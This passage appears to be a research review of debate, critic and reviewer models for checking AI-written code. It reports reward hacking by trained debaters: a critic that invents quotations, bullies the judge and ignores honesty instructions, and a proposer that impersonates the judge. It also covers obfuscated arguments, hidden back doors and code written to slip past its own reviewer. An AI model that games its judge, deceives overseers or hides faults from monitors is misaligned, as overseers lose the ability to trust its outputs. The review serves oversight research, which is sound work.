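The study leaves open the possibility that optimising a critic helps. As the critic becomes more selective, the result depends on fewer of its critiques, so the estimates get noisier just as any real effect should grow. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, optimising the critic seemed to help slightly, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. On some tasks, a critic and a rebuttal had already brought accuracy close to its ceiling, so a stronger critic could add little.

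The debaters had their reasoning turned off to save money, which probably hurt the critic in particular. It had to search for the bug while writing its report, and often raised several false objections before reaching a real one. By then the judge had reason to doubt the critic. A critic that could reason before writing could leave out the false objections.

Having the judge answer in a single word seems to matter less. When Arcadia Alignment let Qwen3.6-35B reason before answering and took eight verdicts on each debate, selection by the judge alone worked better on LiveCodeBench, but the other results hardly changed.

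Best-of-N also differs from training because it can only choose among texts the model already writes. Training can teach a model a trick that persuades the judge on every problem, and testing for this requires an experiment that trains the debaters.

### Training both sides on mathematics

No known experiment has trained a proposer and a critic on code with only a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports such an experiment on competition mathematics. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, was trained as both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the proposer could at first, but the proposer soon overtook it.

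The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the reference answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded the proposer directly for matching them.

| Source of the reward | Proposer's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
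| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers. The size of that gain is uncertain because it rests on three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with reference answers. The statistical analysis also understates the uncertainty because it treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

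With the judge alone, the proposer's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself because a developer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

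MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0. In the code experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the score calculated from Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts is about 0.37 when it judges alone and 0.67 after a debate. In the DeepMind experiment, the score fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when it had a critic.

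Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and did so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

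Rebuttals helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This weakened judge stayed reliable longest when it was given both a critique and a rebuttal, and lost reliability soonest when it was given neither. Rebuttals gave no advantage with the normal judge. They also made almost no difference to judges' verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' study, which used debates between untrained models.

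The main comparison is between no critic and a trained critic, so it can't separate the benefit of training the critic from the benefit of having one. The only evidence on this comes from preliminary experiments, in which frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

This seems to contradict the result on LiveCodeBench, where an ordinary critic was enough. The results may differ because of how long the proposer had to adapt. Best-of-N selects once among finished programs, but during training a proposer has thousands of chances to learn what a frozen critic misses. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a proposer on code against a frozen critic, though the effect on its programs was small. The frozen critics at DeepMind were also separate models, which may have been less suited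 to the task.

### The critic learns to hack the judge

In DeepMind's early experiments, the critic's reports grew much longer during training, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. This is probably because once the critic wins nearly every time, a correct answer gets almost as little reward as a wrong one, so the proposer has little to learn from.

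The researchers responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising longer ones. The critic's private reasoning had no limit. All the main results depend on these limits. Even with them, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the answer. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the proposer's solution.

Instructions to be honest didn't prevent this. One version of the critic's prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct answers. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when it behaved the same as a critic told to argue against the proposer. Its reward was higher whenever the proposer lost, whether or not the answer was right.

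Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment on mathematics by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The proposer could already solve most of the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues think their own experiment is more realistic because it used harder problems and more capable models. The critic learned to exploit the judge in both experiments, and Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen with current models and protocols unless developers restrict the debaters.

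Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself, because after training a developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the critic. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the truth. Some evidence supports this view. When the researchers told both sides to mislead the weakened judge, the judge became less reliable, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate. The argument doesn't apply to code review, where the team wants the critic's report and the judge's verdict.

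### Why winning is not the same as finding faults

Suppose that 74 of every 100 programs are correct, as with the strongest proposer that Elasky and colleagues tested. Let F be the share of faulty programs that the judge rejects and C the share of correct ones that it rejects. A critic that earns 1 for each rejection has an average reward of

0.26 × F + 0.74 × C.

The critic gains 2.6 wins per 100 programs if it raises F by ten percentage points by finding more real faults, but 7.4 if it raises C by ten points by becoming more intimidating. The incentive to intimidate grows as the proposer improves. When 90% of programs are correct, the critic gains 1 win per 100 from the same increase in F and 9 from the same increase in C.

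Rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict would remove the incentive:

0.26 × F + 0.74 × (1 − C).

Training the critic to make verdicts more accurate requires true labels, which are unavailable on the tasks debate is meant for. Kenton and colleagues still tried it in mathematics, to see what the critic could do. They froze the proposer and rewarded the critic whenever the judge reached the true verdict. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it instead for correctly classifying answers as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could often identify wrong answers, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been unlikely to change its verdict.

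Training debaters to win can also make the judge more accurate, as an older experiment on reading comprehension shows. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to argue for one of two answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although it did not reward the debaters for accuracy. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

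The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant repeated itself more. The debaters' tactics also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o, which had received no special training. Across successive versions of the model, debaters' success with one judge correlated with their success with the other at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Rebuttals contributed little. Verdicts were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, and letting the judge read two independent consultants side by side gave 75% accuracy, close to debate's 77%.

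The design favoured honesty in ways that a code critic's usual task does not. Two debaters with opposite answers can both use capital letters or confident language, so these tricks tend to cancel out. A critic that only attacks has no opponent using the same tricks, unless the proposer gets a rebuttal. The judge also couldn't see the story, so quoting it was a good way to win. A code judge already has the program, so a critic has to offer something harder to produce than a quotation, such as an input that makes the program fail.

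### Proposed remedies

Word limits worked in DeepMind's experiments, but they prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest changing the debate protocol or giving the judge explicit rules instead. Elasky and colleagues propose letting the critic agree with the proposer without gaining anything. DeepMind's preliminary experiments are some evidence against this, because allowing draws did no better than training with the judge alone, but their rules may have differed from the ones Elasky and colleagues propose.

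Another approach is to make the judge harder to sway. Zhou had judges commit to their own solution before assessing the proposer's. On the LiveCodeBench programs, this reduced the gap between approval and correctness from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method therefore helps least when the judge is much weaker than the proposer. Zhou tested it without a critic, so nobody knows whether it would protect a judge from spurious objections.

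Where tests exist, developers can reward the critic for agreeing with the test results instead of for winning, as Cao and He did. Their critic's estimates of a program's chance of passing were off by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for a critic that had only a prompt. Training the critic and the proposer together, instead of training the critic first, produced a proposer that solved about 2 percentage points more of the problems. This supports DeepMind's view that a critic should keep up with the proposer, though here the critic could not be rewarded for false objections because it was scored against test results.

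There is some theoretical reason to have debaters cooperate instead of compete. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note that earlier proofs about debate assume the debaters already know how the judge decides. If debaters have to learn this from verdicts, in some cases opponents never learn to give the right answers, while partners who share the goal of being right make only a fixed number of mistakes.

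Lechner and colleagues also prove that a judge's errors can cause a larger number of mistakes by the learner. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels lead to roughly k extra mistakes in the long run. In learning from debates, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k on some problems that a learner could master after d mistakes with a perfect judge. These problems are worst cases built for a proof. Cooperation also has a weakness, because a developer would have to make sure that both models were actually aiming for the right answer.

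Prover–estimator debate, a more elaborate protocol, did badly in its first trial. One model splits a claim into smaller ones, and a second estimates the probability that each is true. The first then picks the estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two models to do this on reading comprehension and found that they either exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative play. The models had only 1 billion parameters and sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the poor result may be due more to the models than to the protocol.

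For code, a computer could check part of what the critic claims. In the random-walk problem, simulating the walk a few thousand times for N = 2 and M = 1 would give an average close to 5, exposing both the program's mistake and the critic's.

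## What happens to errors the critic cannot find?

Running a program can expose a false objection, but it can't make up for a true one that the critic never raised. When a critic reports no faults, the judge can't tell from the report whether the program is correct or the critic missed something. The report's value depends on what share of programs are faulty, how often the critic misses a fault, and whether another critique would miss the same faults.

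### What an empty report is worth

Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 programs for a set of hard problems, and only 100 are correct. A critic catches 90% of the faulty programs and never flags a correct one. It reports 810 of the 900 faulty programs and passes the other 90, along with all 100 correct ones. Only about 53% of the 190 programs that pass are correct, so a judge who accepts them all would be wrong almost half the time.

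Suppose the judge asks for a second critique of the surviving programs. If the critiques miss faults independently, the second one catches 81 of the 90 faulty programs, and 92% of those that remain are correct. If the critic can never detect those 90 faults, the second critique catches none of them, and the share of correct programs stays at 53%. The table also includes a middle case, in which the critic can never detect 45 of the faults and missed the other 45 by chance.

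| Critiques | Correct survivors if every miss is bad luck | If half the missed faults are invisible | If all the missed faults are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 92% | 68% | 53% |
| 3 | 99% | 69% | 53% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 69% | 53% |

If b is the share of faulty programs whose faults are invisible, and m is the chance that one critique misses a visible fault, the share of faulty programs that survive k critiques is

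b + (1 − b) × m^k.

More critiques shrink the second term but leave b unchanged, so programs with invisible faults make up a growing share of the faulty programs that remain. In the middle case, they are 5% of the faulty programs before any review, 50% of those that survive one critique and 95% of those that survive two.

Training can have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains the proposer to write each kind of program as often as it appears among the programs that survive the critic, then repeats this several times with the same critic. In the middle case, the share of programs that the critic objects to falls from 81% to almost zero, but 31% of the programs are still wrong. Real training could be worse, because the proposer might also learn new ways to get faulty programs past the critic, as in judge hacking.

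A program in which the critic finds no errors is more likely to be correct when the proposer usually succeeds, as in the earlier example, where 74 of every 100 programs were correct. But the critic and the proposer can both fail on hard problems, as they did in McAleese and colleagues' experiment with contest programs.

### Do different models miss the same faults?

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of these were code modules, and the others were technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Reviews by different models also overlapped less. Both reviews found 37% to 46% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52% when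 the same model wrote both reviews.

The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain might have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from pairing two different models. On the code modules alone, Claude's reviews scored highest. The study is small, and Song kept no raw output from the Claude reviews. But even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, so adding a second model doesn't remove the problem.

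Stronger evidence on code comes from studies of whether different models write the same bugs, because a computer can test the programs on a huge number of inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each independently wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. This time, AI coding agents using 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed 200 initial tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

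At least two programs failed together on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. A few recurring bugs caused most of the shared failures, and many of these bugs were in parts where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the failures had been independent, however, the average would have been less than one in the million inputs.

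*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar shortfall. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability improvement expected if their failures were independent, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three. A critic that solves the problem itself to find the correct output could misread the specification in the same way as the proposer and approve the resulting code. Judges can also share mistakes, as Zhou's panel of three did.

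Evidence from multiple-choice questions, not code, suggests that critics could share more of the errors they are meant to find as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different developers.

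Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They built on a measure that removes the agreement two models would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two critics each give the right verdict on 90% of programs. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. They are then both wrong on 7% of programs rather than 1%.

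Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Some of the rise in shared errors could come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to make the same mistake. These cases would make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improved. But faulty keys can't easily explain why the coding agents' failures clustered in a few identifiable bugs. Changing the type of judge may not be enough to prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of grading written work, reports correlated errors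 between language models and another kind of AI judge, including when the language models came from their developers' higher tiers.

### Thinking time and AI-written code

Trębacz and colleagues measured the recall of OpenAI's code reviewer, which is the share of known faults it found. Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on AI-written code from Codex, which used the same underlying model as the reviewer. When they limited how much the reviewer could think, recall fell faster on the AI-written code.

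This might reflect a shared blind spot or a difference in difficulty. The reviewer found many of the faults when it had more time, so it could detect those. But its predecessor had supplied the list of known faults, so the test could not include any fault that both would miss. The test therefore can't show how many faults would remain with an unlimited budget. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

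### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Debate can fail even when the critic suspects that a program is wrong. Suppose a proposer submits a large payroll program with a 1,000-step argument that it is correct. Each step concerns one piece of the code, and step 612 is wrong because two pieces can update the same record at once. The proposer and the critic have both seen enough similar programs to be fairly sure that this one has a fault, but neither can find the faulty step or an input that exposes the fault.

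The critic can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, there is only a 2% chance that step 612 is among them. A dishonest critic could make the same complaint about a correct program with an equally long argument. The judge would probably find 20 sound steps in both cases and have no way to tell the programs apart.

When a critic cannot find the error in an argument, debate runs into the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this problem arose when people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater made a plausible intermediate claim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about a 50% chance of being true otherwise, then argued from that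 claim and repeated the process. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten independent claims of this kind, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

Halving a dispute about a program's run avoids this problem because an honest party can compute the state at the halfway point and see which half contains the error. In other disputes, someone can know that an error exists without knowing where it is. For example, a fast test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without finding any of its factors. If a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value and none above it, one of these claims must be false, but finding out which could require factoring the number.

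Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause real trouble, because an honest debater might convince the judge that the fast test is easier to check than a search for factors. They found no similar way to discredit the physics arguments. They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw. For the payroll program, this would be true if the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong. Checking 20 random steps would then find an error about 88% of the time.

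*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post on the theory, discusses letting the critic give the proposer related problems whose answers the critic already knows. For code, the critic might plant a bug in a similar function and ask the proposer to find it. If the proposer failed, the judge would have reason to trust it less when it said the original function was correct. The approach works for some kinds of problem but not others.

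### How prover–estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve the critic of having to locate the flaw. Instead, the critic estimates how likely each part of the proposer's argument is to be true. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. Applied to a program, the debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer says whether the program is correct, and the critic gives the probability that it is. The proposer earns a small reward that grows with the probability the critic gives to its answer.
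2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits its claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol compares what these new probabilities imply about the larger claim with the critic's earlier estimate. The proposer gains if the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
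5. The proposer picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes.
6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the protocol compares this verdict with the critic's last estimate.

The critic loses whatever the proposer gains. Suppose a program has ten modules and one contains a flaw, but neither model can tell which. The critic can say that the program is certainly faulty and that exactly one module is to blame, with each equally likely. This gives every module a 90% chance of being correct. The proposer then picks a module and says that 90% is too low. If the module is correct, the proposer gains 0.1 times the stake, and if it is the faulty one, the proposer loses 0.9 times the stake. On average, the gain is

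0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A critic that had to name the faulty module would be wrong nine times out of ten. If it gives honest probabilities instead, the proposer can't benefit from a flaw that neither of them can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities always exist and that the critic needs only somewhat more computation than the proposer to produce them. But their procedure for constructing this critic requires the true answers, so it can't be used for training. Their bound on the critic's computation also grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so each round can split a claim into only a few smaller ones.

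The critic must also know what the proposer knows. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if only the proposer knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the guarantee depends on this shared knowledge, which the critic could have if, for example, the two are the same model and the critic can see the proposer's reasoning. Otherwise, a proposer that had deliberately planted a back door might be able to hide it.

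### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest critic can use the same tactic against a correct program. Suppose all ten modules are correct, but the critic again says that exactly one is faulty and that each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The critic's estimate is off by 100 percentage points for the whole program but by only 10 for each module. An honest proposer can expose the small error in a later round, but the stakes have to rise enough to make up for what the proposer lost earlier.

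How much these errors matter depends on how much a small error in the parts can affect the conclusion. Suppose the verdict on each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for every ε and however the errors depend on one another. In the example, each module's verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion has a 100% chance, which is ten times as high, so ρ is 10.

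Now suppose the conclusion depends on a majority of 12 pieces of evidence, and eight support it. Overturning any two of the eight would remove the majority. If someone picks the two at random, each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain to change. For this argument, ρ is 4.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for the majority argument and 1,000 for the argument that needs all ten modules to be correct. Splitting a claim into ten parts three times also produces 1,000 small claims, so for that argument the protocol doesn't really reduce the work compared with checking everything.

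An argument that a program is correct usually fails if any one part is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the proposer could instead supply enough tests to make correct behaviour likely even if the critic doubts any one of them. This would show that the program probably works, but not that it works on every input. The tests also have to provide independent evidence. If one model wrote the program and all the tests, a single misreading of the specification could make them all wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges can tell when evidence is independent.

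If an honest proposer can't find a sufficiently stable argument, the protocol rejects its correct program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail. Barnes replied that her original problem was to distinguish honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can always avoid deception by rejecting both. In her view, the protocol does not solve the physics examples that first revealed the problem.

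The theory's main theorem originally defined stability incorrectly. A revision in July 2026, with three new co-authors, corrected the definition and the proof.

### Training a proposer and an estimator

The theory predicts honest answers at an equilibrium, where the critic has fully adapted to the proposer and the proposer can't do better by changing its strategy. Guan and Hou's reading-comprehension experiments did not reach an equilibrium with models of 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Stronger models judged the final claims. The critic learned from these verdicts after every batch of debates, while the proposer learned from them only after every fifth batch, to give the critic time to adapt.

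With the smallest model, the critic's accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed its behaviour. The larger models did little better. In one debate, the proposer's smaller claims were mostly unrelated to the original claim, and the critic gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to scale. Their experiments can't establish this, because the models struggled with the basic tasks of splitting claims and estimating probabilities. The results also don't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, because nobody planted hidden flaws in the debates, which were too short to produce the long arguments the protocol is meant to handle.

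### Dealing with the faults that remain

Giving the critic more computing power helps most with faults it can see but sometimes misses. In the middle case of the invented example, this could catch up to 45 of the 90 faulty survivors. The benefit depends on how a team uses the extra computing power. In earlier work, Song found that a second round of review in the same session raised false alarms by 62% without finding more of the errors. More thinking can also make an apparently invisible fault visible, so even when further critiques find nothing, a team can't know how many invisible faults remain.

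Unrelated critics can catch some faults that the original critic would always miss. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes requiring approval for each change from several independent agents, perhaps based on different models. This would increase false alarms. If five critics each independently rejected 10% of correct programs, together they would reject 41% of them. Critics that are both capable and different may also be hard to find. In Song's experiment, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from Claude but was no better a reviewer than Claude itself, and Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models made the most similar errors.

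*The End of Code Review* also recommends training reviewers to say "I don't know" instead of silently approving a program. A judge could then distinguish a thorough check that found nothing from a failed attempt to understand the code. But this works only if the critic recognises when it doesn't understand the code, and it may not recognise its own blind spots.

Another response is to make programs easier to check. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the proposer write out the whole argument, so the critic can examine every step instead of guessing which branch contains the flaw. For a large code change, this could mean explaining how and why every piece works, which may take more work than writing the code.

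Training a model to write checkable answers can make those answers less accurate, an effect called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model only to find correct solutions and another to translate them into a form that a weaker model can check. A team that did this for code would have to run the translated program, not the original, because the translator could remove a bug from the version under review and leave it in the original.

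The strictest policy is to reject any program without a formal proof. In the invented example, suppose the proposer can prove 60 of its 100 correct programs, and each formal statement exactly matches what the user wants. The judge then accepts only those 60 and rejects the other 40 correct programs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which debaters would have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use prover–estimator debate for claims that depend on human judgement.

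A formal statement can contain the same mistake as the program, as in the /safedir example. The shared failures that Ron and colleagues found suggest that such mistakes are most likely where the specification is difficult or ambiguous. Unrelated critics might therefore be most useful for reviewing the statement, especially if it is much shorter than the code.

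## What does AI code review show in daily use?

Few software teams prove their programs correct, but many now have an AI reviewer comment on each proposed change before they merge it into the shared code. OpenAI's reviewer reads every change to the company's own repositories, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. No experiment covers nearly as much code. But nobody labels all those changes correct or incorrect, so daily use shows more about how people respond to an AI reviewer than about how often it is right.

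### When a comment is worth a developer's time

Rearranging the expected-value formula from the December 2025 account by Trębacz and colleagues gives the probability of being right above which the reviewer should speak up:

p > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

The first row of the table repeats the earlier example, and the other rows change its made-up times, which are in minutes. In every row, a false alarm wastes 5 minutes on top of the time spent checking.

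| What the comment reports | Saved if it is right | Time to check | Report if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bug | 60 | 10 | 23% |
| A bug that would cause an outage | 600 | 10 | 2.5% |
| An ordinary bug that is hard to confirm | 60 | 60 | never worth it |
| A spelling mistake in private notes | 1 | 2 | never worth it |

The spelling mistake isn't worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain of it. The hour of checking in the third row is realistic. In a talk about the system, Trębacz described several occasions when a comment on her own code looked wrong and it took her an hour to see that it was right. A failing input makes a reported bug quicker to check, so a reviewer that supplies one can report bugs it is less sure of.

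OpenAI prioritizes reducing false alarms because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Suppose the code under review contains 100 bugs. A noisy reviewer reports 80 of them along with 160 false alarms, and a quiet one reports 60 along with 15 false alarms. If developers read only a third of the noisy reviewer's comments but all of the quiet one's, they will see about 27 bugs from the noisy reviewer and 60 from the quiet one.

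Nobody reads the reports of a checker used in training. With no time spent checking them, the threshold for an ordinary bug falls from 23% to 8%. The checker can also receive extra information about the task, while a reviewer of everyday code often has to guess what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one model for both training and everyday review. A model trained to write code that passes an oversensitive checker may start to write overcautious or stilted code, which would make later review harder.

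### What the companies count

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of the reactions users left on comments were positive.

An accepted comment doesn't prove that there was a bug, because the author may have made a harmless edit that was quicker than arguing, especially if Codex could do the editing. Authors may also reject correct comments, as Trębacz nearly did. The reactions come only from people who chose to leave one. Some of the 64% of AI-written changes that drew no comment were presumably fine and others had faults that the reviewer missed, but the figures don't show how many of each there were.

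The reviewer and the proposer are the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that Codex is learning to write code that gets past its own reviewer. They compare AI-written and human-written changes by how often the reviewer finds problems that code authors act on, and conclude that it remains similarly effective. The 46% and 53% are weak evidence for this. If Codex learned to hide half its bugs, the reviewer would make fewer comments, but code authors might act on the same share of them. A fall in the number of comments would be better evidence of hidden bugs, but the account gives the comment rate only for AI-written changes. It also reports that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which is a more relevant measure, but gives no number.

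Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a more expensive reviewer, in which several agents look for bugs and check one another's findings. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they would have missed it. A person still has to approve each change.

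Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The actual rate of false alarms could be higher, because busy engineers may ignore a bad comment instead of marking it.

### Three ways to count a useful comment

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects, up to November 2025. Reviewers in these projects can propose replacement code that the programmer can apply directly. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 replacements that AI reviewers proposed, compared with 56.5% of the 25,673 that human reviewers proposed.

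A suggestion counted as adopted only if the merged code was closer to it than to the original code, so an author who fixed the bug in another way counted as rejecting it. In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that people had replied to, 28.7% were incorrect, and for 24.0% someone had applied a different fix. These shares may not hold for suggestions that drew no reply, and at least 85% of the conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. Human reviewers also have an advantage in getting suggestions adopted that is unrelated to accuracy, since they can often withhold approval until the author complies.

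Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, used a looser measure on 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread resolved. Developers resolved 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% by Cursor and 54.8% by Codex. Copilot may have scored highest because it asked for easier changes. Only 18% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects, and many of the others concerned documentation or style. For Cursor and Codex, about 88% of resolved comments concerned functional defects.

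The label also misses some successes. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in unresolved threads. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice without marking the thread as resolved. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the agent was wrong. For example, one agent warned about an input that the program already handled four lines earlier.

Company studies differ in the same way. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a resolution rate of nearly 40% for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines. The table shows how much the rate depends on what researchers count.

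| Source | What counts as success | Rate for AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong, Noei and colleagues | The merged code resembles the suggested code | 16.6% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code after the comment | 46% to 53% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9% |

None of these measures shows that the programmer fixed the bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. After a reviewer points this out, the programmer reformats the line, so the review site marks the comment as outdated even though the bug is still there. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version rejects both, but then an edit to another function lets zero through again.

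Alenezi built a set of such histories from small Python programs. A rule that treated a comment as settled once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the fault remained. Alenezi built these problems into the histories, so the percentage does not show how common they are in real projects. A better method turned each comment into tests and reran them whenever the code they depended on changed. With tests written from the comments alone, this method caught 88.3% of the faults that came back.

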